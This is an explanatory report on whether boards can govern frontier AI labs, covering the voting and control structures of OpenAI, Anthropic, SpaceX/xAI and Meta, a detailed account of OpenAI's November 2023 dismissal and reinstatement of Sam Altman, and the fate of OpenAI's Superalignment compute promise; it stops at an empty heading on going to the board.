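# Can a board keep AGI development safe? Leadership choices and the limits of internal governance at frontier AI labs

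## What a board can decide, and who controls each lab

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though each company words its definition differently. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their leaders describe the work as dangerous. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

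Some AI labs have written a public mission, such as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, into their charters or other legal documents, and have given a board, or a body that elects the board, the job of putting that mission above profit. Can the people who legally govern a lab make its work safer by choosing its leaders and deciding what they may do? That depends largely on the powers that company law gives the board and on who can vote to elect it.

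### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company's shareholders normally elect its directors, who together form the board. The board makes the largest decisions and appoints the officers, who are the chief executive and the other managers running the business from day to day. Large companies usually give these roles to different people so that someone other than the chief executive can judge the chief executive's work, but the separation is often incomplete. Elon Musk is founder, chief executive and board chairman of SpaceX, the rocket company that took over his AI lab xAI in February 2026, and he also holds most of the shareholder votes, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

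Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests above their own. Courts rarely overturn a decision made in good faith by informed directors with no personal stake in it. A board therefore has wide room to conclude that a model is not ready for release or that a chief executive is the wrong person for the job.

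A lab's legal form determines whose interests its directors serve. In an ordinary company, they serve the shareholders' long-term interests, so they may spend heavily on safety, but only to protect the company's value. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to private owners. Its directors serve a charitable purpose and often choose their own successors, and a state attorney general oversees them. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and has since put a for-profit company underneath it.

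A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between the two. It has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

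Delaware's statute doesn't say how much weight a board must give each of the three interests it balances. A board that holds back a profitable model for a year can defend the decision as balancing, and so can a board that releases it. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the result. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, PBC status allows directors to put something ahead of profit. It does much less to make them do so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic has told investors it chose not to build image and video generators so that its computing power goes to research and safety. An ordinary company could have made the same choice to stay commercially focused, so the example is weak evidence that the legal form influences decisions.

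### What a board can do

A board's strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, because so much of what a lab does depends on that person. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Replacing the chief executive is also a crude way to change a lab's decisions, because the board has to find a successor who will decide differently while facing the same staff, investors and rivals.

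A board can also shape its own membership, since directors often fill vacancies between elections. Their choices affect what the board can understand. In July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of the digital bank Nubank and of Bank of New York Mellon to its board, ahead of a possible share listing, Asianet Newsable reported. The Bank of New York Mellon chief executive chairs the audit committee. Such executives know how to prepare a company for the stock market, which is a different skill from judging the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

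Managers usually decide whether to release a model and under what safeguards. A board can reserve these decisions for itself or give them to a committee of directors, and it can do the same with earlier decisions, such as whether to start a very large training run. To make any of these decisions well, directors need information, and they depend on the people they supervise for it. Directors have a legal right to see the company's records, but they have to know what to ask for.

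The board also approves the budget, so it can set aside staff and computing power for safety research, and it sets senior pay, so it can reward something other than growth. But pay can weaken the board's control if it gives more votes to an executive whose performance the board should judge. SpaceX has issued Musk about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which become fully his only if he meets performance and other conditions, but he can already vote them. At ten votes a share, they carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

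All of these are formal powers, meaning what a body may decide under the company's legal documents. Effective power is what it can decide and uphold, given how staff, investors and partners can respond. For example, the three directors of a restaurant company may have the legal right to dismiss its celebrated head chef at any meeting. But if the cooks would follow her to a new restaurant across the street, the regulars would follow the cooks, and the bank lent its money because of her reputation, the directors would be left with a lease and an empty kitchen. They therefore have almost no effective power over her, and may never call the vote.

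An AI lab depends on people and companies that its board doesn't control. Its senior researchers are in demand at rival labs, and it often uses computing power owned by other companies. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments came to about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a lab's board voted to slow development, the lab would still have to meet such commitments.

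### Who elects the directors, and who can dismiss the chief executive

The table below shows who controls each lab as of late 2026. The evidence is firmest for Anthropic and SpaceX, which sold shares to the public that year and had to describe their voting arrangements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain in detail because they rest on press reports and general knowledge of the companies, without confirmation from a filing. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is private, and its voting arrangements are unconfirmed.

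| Lab | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who could remove the chief executive | Controlling shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | The PBC's board, whose members the Foundation can replace | No individual; the Foundation controls the board |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, on the stock market since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the co-founders and public shareholders elect three | The board; the trust has no direct power to do so | The seven co-founders jointly on general votes, but not over the board majority |
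| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders, with unequal votes | Alphabet's management for the head of the lab; Alphabet's board for Alphabet's own chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Shareholders, with unequal votes | The board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Holders of Class B shares elect 51%; all voting shareholders elect the rest | Only the holders of Class B shares | Musk |
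| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Anthropic's trust and its co-founders share control of the company. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the majority of the board, while a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. NDTV Profit pointed out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the prospectus describes no power for the trust to dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei directly. A company spokesperson had also said the trust lacked this power in December 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust would have to act through its four directors, who could carry an ordinary majority vote on the seven-member board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule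 the trust. If he is right, the trust has a weaker hold on the board than its four seats suggest.

Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but its audit committee must still consist entirely of independent directors. SpaceX's chief executive controls the company, while KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the trust as Anthropic's controller. Anthropic's controller is therefore separate from its managers and can, at least on paper, change the board that judges them.

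### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Meta and SpaceX both have two classes of voting shares, as many American technology companies do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that founders and insiders at such companies typically get 10 or even 20 votes per share, while ordinary shareholders get one. Meta's board has the usual right to dismiss the chief executive, but Zuckerberg holds that post, chairs the board and controls more than half of the shareholder votes. The directors know that if they dismissed him, he could replace them with others who would reinstate him, so they are effectively advisers.

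Meta's other shareholders have little more leverage, because they could not outvote Zuckerberg even if they all voted together. For years activists tried to raise children's safety at the annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reported. Companies with scattered owners also ignore activists, so the payment does not prove that Meta would have acted sooner under a different voting structure.

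SpaceX has gone further and removed even its board's formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Boards usually keep that power even where a founder has most of the votes, according to the governance experts in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. Under SpaceX's charter, nobody can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director without a majority of the votes held by Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B makes up about 44% of the company's shares and 88.5% of its votes. On the terms of the June 2026 offering, Musk holds 91.6% of Class B and 82.4% of the votes overall, or 84.4% counting his options. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a group of fund overseers had objected in a letter to the company that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

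Holders of Class B shares can also remove the directors they elect, with or without cause. They can do so by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so Musk can replace a majority of SpaceX's board by signing a document.

Musk would keep this control even if he sold a very large number of his shares. A Class B share generally turns into an ordinary Class A share when its holder sells it, so sales shrink the class whose majority counts. The other holders have about 477 million Class B shares between them. Musk needs only slightly more than that, less than 4% of all the company's shares, to keep electing 51% of the directors and blocking his own removal. If the others sell, he needs fewer. The company cannot dilute his control by issuing Class B shares to outsiders, because the charter reserves new ones for Musk, his family and certain permitted entities.

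A shareholder worried about safety at xAI would have few ways to press the issue. SpaceX's bylaws let a person or group put a proposal to a vote only if they have held voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the total, for six months, and solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so anyone making a proposal would have to solicit Musk.

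Founders defend extra votes as a way to pursue a longer-term vision. The defence has some force for AI safety, because a chief executive whom investors cannot dismiss can delay a product at great cost, but the same votes also let him rush a model's release. Investors have been willing to buy shares on these terms. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That may be because stronger companies are better able to demand such terms, and share prices do not measure harm to outsiders.

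The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which speaks for pension funds and other large shareholders, objects to founder control for a different reason. It told SpaceX that control over matters central to a board's responsibility should not be out of proportion to economic ownership. Giving each share an equal vote would make Musk more answerable to other investors but would do less for safety, because investors lose money when a model is delayed and bear only a small part of the damage a dangerous one could do. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to deal with that mismatch by letting a charity and a group of trustees, respectively, choose most or all of their directors.

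## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled all of OpenAI's activities, so it clearly had the legal right to choose the chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

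Much of the inside account comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, brought against Altman and the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, who voted for the dismissal, testified under oath on 1 October 2025. A member of the forum LessWrong posted the released pages as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than press interviews, but Sutskever was recalling events from two years earlier, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

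### A majority of four

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

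Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because, for most of that time, too many directors were friendly with Altman for a proposal to succeed. He was waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which emerged once Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all resigned by the summer of 2023. Their departures reduced the board from nine members to six, so dismissing Altman required four votes instead of five. Since Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, Sutskever and all three independent directors had to agree.

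The four directors could easily have lost that majority. In October 2023 Toner published a research paper that praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot Claude. According to The Decoder, and to people familiar with the events who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, Altman then met directors one to one to get her off the board and played their statements off against each other. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, the four votes would have fallen to three out of six. The directors therefore had a reason to act fast, which may explain why they left some things undone.

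### The memo and its sources

That autumn Sutskever discussed Altman's conduct with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and sent it to all three in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed.

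Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes about seventy pages of Slack messages, a figure that may cover both memos. It also reports that Sutskever told another director that Altman should not "have his finger on the button" as the company came close to AGI. Sutskever was therefore worried about who would control a very powerful technology, as well as about Altman's management.

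Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had checked very little of what she told him. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the deployment safety board's review before release. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had been reviewed. Another passage claimed that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. That claim came from Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever hadn't asked Lightcap about it either. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted in *OpenAI #16* that Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham disputes the New Yorker's version of that departure.

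In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors could interview, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When asked why he had not approached them himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

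The accusations may still be true. Two executives told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman and described a toxic atmosphere, according to Toner's account in Zeff (2024), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. Murati repeated the central complaint in her own name, in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. She had left OpenAI by then, so she no longer needed to protect Altman or fear him as her manager. The directors probably had good reason for concern, but they hadn't assembled a case that would hold up under hostile questioning.

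### One sentence for the public

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel before a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been fired and that an announcement was coming. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

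The board publicly explained the dismissal in one sentence, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that this had hindered their work, as Fox Business recalled in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. It gave no example. The directors made Murati interim chief executive immediately and pointed out that she already led research, product and safety, according to the announcement in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed him.

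To outsiders, a lack of candour could have meant fraud, a hidden safety problem or a quarrel. Lightcap told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Employees now had to weigh a serious accusation from four directors, most of whom they rarely saw, against a familiar manager's assurance that nothing serious was involved. The directors could have responded by publishing their evidence, but it consisted largely of private messages supplied by Murati, who was now running the company and was not criticising Altman in public.

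Sutskever had badly misjudged how employees would react. He testified that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

### How the decision came apart

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Farrow and Marantz reported that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Altman says he meant to accept the dismissal until others persuaded him to fight, though Mowshowitz thinks the New Yorker's reporting suggests otherwise. Either way, by Saturday the directors faced an organised campaign and had no comparable organisation of their own.

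Executives were among the first to press the board. At a meeting, they told it that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray the mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was legally defensible, because a nonprofit's directors are not always obliged to preserve a business. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he did not think these qualified. To employees, the remark suggested that the board might not even try to save the company, and they later quoted it against the directors.

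A company lawyer also warned the directors that they might breach their duties if OpenAI collapsed. Toner considered this an "intimidation" tactic, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, and said the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI. The warning was legally weak for the same reason that her answer to the executives was defensible. But directors who might be sued over the loss of a company worth tens of billions of dollars would want their own lawyers and a written record of their reasons, and these directors had done little to arrange either.

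#### The successors

The directors had put Murati in charge and had some reason to expect her support, because she had supplied much of the evidence. But by Sunday she was trying to reverse their decision by bringing Altman back.

The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. He promised an independent investigation within thirty days and wrote publicly that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But he had no allies inside OpenAI, and the board had given him little to help him win any. He reportedly told the directors that he would leave unless they showed him evidence for their decision. An outside chief executive can succeed when the staff are willing to wait for results, but OpenAI's staff were already preparing to leave.

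That weekend the board also considered a merger with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the directors about the proposal on a call, and that he did not know which side had approached the other. On a later call, Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. She has denied his version, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, finds her denial highly credible.

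The merger talks were very brief. A merger could have given the board experienced leaders who understood the technology and shared its stated concern for safety, but it would have handed OpenAI to a rival without the consent of its staff or of Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power. It would also have made Altman's supporters more confident that the directors wanted something other than an honest chief executive.

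#### The share sale

OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They depended on occasional offers from outside investors to buy shares at a fixed price. One such offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, was pending that November at a reported valuation of $86 billion, about three times the valuation earlier in the year.

Altman's dismissal put the planned sale of employees' shares to Thrive in doubt. An engineer with shares worth $2 million at the offered price might have planned to buy a house within weeks. Those shares could be worth a small fraction of that if her most valuable colleagues left. She could see that Altman's return would protect her savings, whether or not he had misled the board. The directors couldn't reassure her, because they had no other buyer and couldn't force Thrive to complete the purchase.

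#### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company and that colleagues could join them.

Employees who resign usually give up a salary and a research project for an uncertain future. But Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff pay and computing power, and it had rights to use OpenAI's existing models, so they could continue much of their work under Altman at Microsoft. OpenAI could not use contracts to stop them, since California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. It also could not easily retaliate against Microsoft, because it ran its own models on Microsoft's computers.

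If most of the staff had accepted the offer, OpenAI's research would have continued inside an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to the mission. By the board's own standards, this would have been worse for safety. The board could have kept its authority over the nonprofit but lost almost all of its influence over the technology.

#### The staff letter

On the same Monday, employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. The letter received 738 signatures, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*. That was roughly 96% of the company's staff of about 770. Murati signed first, according to the account drawn from Hao's book. Sutskever also signed and publicly expressed regret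 for his part in the dismissal.

After Sutskever changed sides, the board's majority fell to three of the four directors still in office, which was still enough to refuse. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and understood its research from the inside. The other three could not replace 700 specialists, and hiring even a few dozen would have taken months.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed on Altman's return. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman, and by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat. The departing directors had therefore won some concessions, including the investigation,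 D'Angelo's place on the new board, and the exclusion of Altman and Brockman from it. Altman became a director again less than four months later, when the investigation ended.

### Trust, safety and the investigation

Toner gave her first long account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), partially transcribed in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. For example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release on Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety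 processes.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months, so the staff may not have thought it needed the board's attention. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement from which he did not profit. That addresses the suspicion that he gained personally, but it does not explain why the directors did not know about the arrangement. The complaint about safety processes matters most, because the directors could not judge whether those processes worked if the descriptions they received were wrong.

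Toner has said that the cause was a loss of trust and not a dispute over safety. She also called reports that a research breakthrough known as Q* had prompted the decision "totally false", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board's job was to make sure the company did the right thing, and that it could not do that job without reliable information from the chief executive. The dismissal was therefore relevant to safety even if no particular dangerous model prompted it, because the directors believed they would not know if such a model existed.

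Altman has given a different account of the same breakdown. People on a tense call after his dismissal told Farrow and Marantz that directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he didn't recall saying it. In March 2024 he said that he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more grace. In January 2025 he called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended him in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, writing that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone".

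Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

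OpenAI presented this as support for Altman, and Taylor said that the board had full confidence in him. But the review found only that his conduct did not require the board to dismiss him. Very little conduct short of a crime requires dismissal, and a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the lawyers reached their conclusions or shared the full report inside or outside the company. The directors who commissioned the review also had an interest in its result, since they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

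In their Economist reply, Taylor and Summers also wrote that Altman had been forthcoming with them over six months of nearly daily contact. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the reply deeply misleading. Taylor and Summers's experience is evidence of how Altman behaved after his return, but it is much weaker evidence of how he had treated the earlier board, because by then he knew that lawyers were examining his candour.

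### Was the board unprepared, powerless or wrong?

Many critics accept the directors' complaint but think they carried out the dismissal badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced in board matters. According to the commentary in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, the directors kept their discussions secret for weeks and could have used that time to consult lawyers, prepare clear statements and ask the complaining executives to speak on the record. Mowshowitz believes that the dismissal would have lasted, and Murati could have remained chief executive, if those involved had explained themselves from the start.

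This reading explains why support for the decision collapsed so quickly and why the public reason persuaded so few people. It explains less well why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return, since they already knew the evidence better than anyone. Perhaps they had expected a calm handover and changed their minds when the company seemed about to break up. In that case, a fuller explanation would have helped only if it had prevented the panic.

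Another view is that no preparation would have been enough, because staff and investors held the effective power. Even a well-documented case against Altman would not have completed the share sale or given the board its own computing power, and Microsoft could make its offer whether or not the accusations were true. This view explains why the dismissal failed even though the board had full legal power, and why even people who had criticised Altman wanted him back.

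The 96% figure does not show that almost all employees preferred Altman. Toner said they had been given a choice between his return with a new board and the destruction of OpenAI. If most of them would happily have worked for either Altman or Murati and mainly wanted the company to survive, an engineer who expected her colleagues to leave would still have signed, because staying would have meant working at a company with few staff left. Her signature would then have given the next engineer the same reason to sign. Employees also gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning, and the board gave way before anyone learned how many of the 738 would have gone to Microsoft.

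The first two days were therefore very important. If Murati had defended the decision on Friday evening and several research leaders had publicly promised to stay, employees might have expected the company to survive, and the same reasoning would have worked in the board's favour. But Altman would still have had allies, and the share sale would still have been in doubt. Preparation would have improved the board's chances, but it is hard to say whether they would have been better than 50%.

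The third possibility is that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman. A memo built mainly on one executive's screenshots is a poor basis for dismissing a chief executive, and the directors gave him no chance to answer it. WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct did not mandate removal fits this reading, as do the favourable accounts from Achiam, Taylor and Summers. The announcement may also have been vague because the directors had no single example serious enough to persuade the public.

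The directors could have been right to distrust Altman even if no single incident justified dismissal. A board relies on hundreds of ordinary statements from its chief executive, and it can't check them all. Murati's testimony in 2026 makes it harder to dismiss the complaint as a misunderstanding by outside directors. Mowshowitz thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying, but accepts that he is better suited to run OpenAI than a generic replacement. The directors had to decide whether Altman was trustworthy, and also whether OpenAI would be safer under his likely successor.

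The evidence best fits the view that the directors had reasonable grounds for the dismissal, checked them badly, and then found that few people at the company would follow their orders. It does not show that OpenAI would have been safer if the dismissal had stood, since the staff might still have left for Microsoft under a new chief executive.

### What a dismissal needs

The most basic requirement is that directors check the evidence themselves. At OpenAI this would have meant speaking to Kwon, Lightcap and the other people named in Sutskever's memo, preferably through outside lawyers. But each interview would have added a person who might warn Altman, and both Sutskever and Toner believed that he would defeat the effort if he heard of it. WilmerHale's review took more than three months, and no board could have kept an inquiry of that size secret.

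Directors could avoid some of this difficulty by suspending a chief executive during an investigation. Employees would then have to wait for a finding instead of accepting a decision by people they hardly knew. Suspension also carries risks, since Altman could have organised support during three months of leave as effectively as he did in the four days after his dismissal. But the board would have had a better answer to anyone who asked for its evidence, and it could have reinstated him without losing authority.

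Before voting to dismiss a chief executive, a board needs to know whether the successor agrees with the decision, will defend it to the staff and will stay if colleagues threaten to leave. Murati had agreed to serve as interim chief executive, but the directors seem to have mistaken her complaints about Altman for support for his removal. Many people who complain to a board about their manager want the manager to behave better, and may be horrified to be given the manager's job.

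The staff's support is harder to obtain in advance, because the directors can't ask 770 people about a secret. But they can know the leading researchers well enough to predict their reactions. Sutskever said he interacted with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023 and saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. Directors who appear only at meetings will struggle to win employees' loyalty from someone who hired many of them. If the board had waited until the share sale was complete, employees would have had less money at stake in the dismissal, though Toner might have lost her seat in the meantime.

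A board that replaces its chief executive also needs to keep the company's funding and computing power. OpenAI's board could have asked Nadella before the vote what Microsoft would do, though he might have told Altman. In the longer term, a board could protect itself with supply and funding contracts that continue under any chief executive it chooses. Few investors would agree to this without major concessions, since they often invest because of the person in charge. Anthropic has a similar weakness, since SpaceX can end their chip contracts at short notice.

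Last, the board needs a reason it can publish. A board can stay silent when the chief executive leaves quietly. According to 中国企业家杂志, Nvidia gave no reason when its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after 33 years in charge, and it made its finance chief interim chief executive. Altman was contesting his dismissal, so his supporters offered the explanations that the directors did not. The directors needed to describe two or three incidents, confirmed by witnesses willing to be named, and explain how each had prevented the board from doing its work. If the witnesses were too frightened to be named, the directors should have expected them to be too frightened to defend the dismissal.

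OpenAI's board had a complaint, a majority and the legal power to act, but it had only partial evidence and no dependable successor, and it could not count on the staff or the funding. A board that lacks most of the five requirements can hardly enforce a dismissal, and a chief executive who has survived one attempt will probably expect to survive the next. Even a board that meets all five could still choose the wrong person.

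Toner still defends the vote. In November 2026, she said on Decoder, The Verge's podcast, that of course she would do it again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported that she wanted the discussion to go beyond Altman's character. She said the world is in a bad position if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures and a role for more people with more perspectives.

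Sutskever said in his deposition that he expected whoever ends up in charge of AGI to very likely be skilled at using power. He compared the choice to choosing between politicians, and thought it would be very hard for somebody like a saint to reach the position. If he is right, a board that replaces its chief executive will probably choose someone with similar talents, and will need reliable information and working checks on that person too.

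## What a senior researcher can do

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Researchers with that much influence could also use it to make a lab more careful. A senior researcher who thinks her company is on a dangerous course can argue with managers, bargain for resources, go to the board or speak publicly. She can also resign, start a rival lab or join a board.

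In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation (exit) from trying to change it by complaining or arguing (voice). The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But people who have left can no longer argue from inside, and Hirschman thought that those who care most about a problem are often the first to go. He also saw that leaving doesn't always get people away from the problem. Parents who take their child out of a failing public school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a lab's models can harm a researcher even after she leaves.

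### The promise to the Superalignment team

Arguments inside a company rarely become public, especially when the researcher wins. OpenAI's Superalignment team is an exception because the company publicly announced its commitment to the team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) for systems far more intelligent than their makers. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

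The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power and the company kept buying more. Suppose a lab has secured 100,000 chips and promises 20,000 of them to a safety team. If it has a million chips three years later, it can keep its promise while giving the team only 2% of its computing power.

OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Leike resigned that month. He wrote on X that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

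OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that month. The criticism may have sped up that decision, but the committee did not restore the team or its computing power.

Leike and Sutskever had a public promise, but nobody outside management could enforce it, and Sutskever lost his board seat four months after the announcement. They could have asked for a specific number of chips each quarter and for the board to approve that number in the budget. The best time for a researcher to ask for such terms is before she joins, or while managers still fear that her whole team might leave.

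### Going to the board

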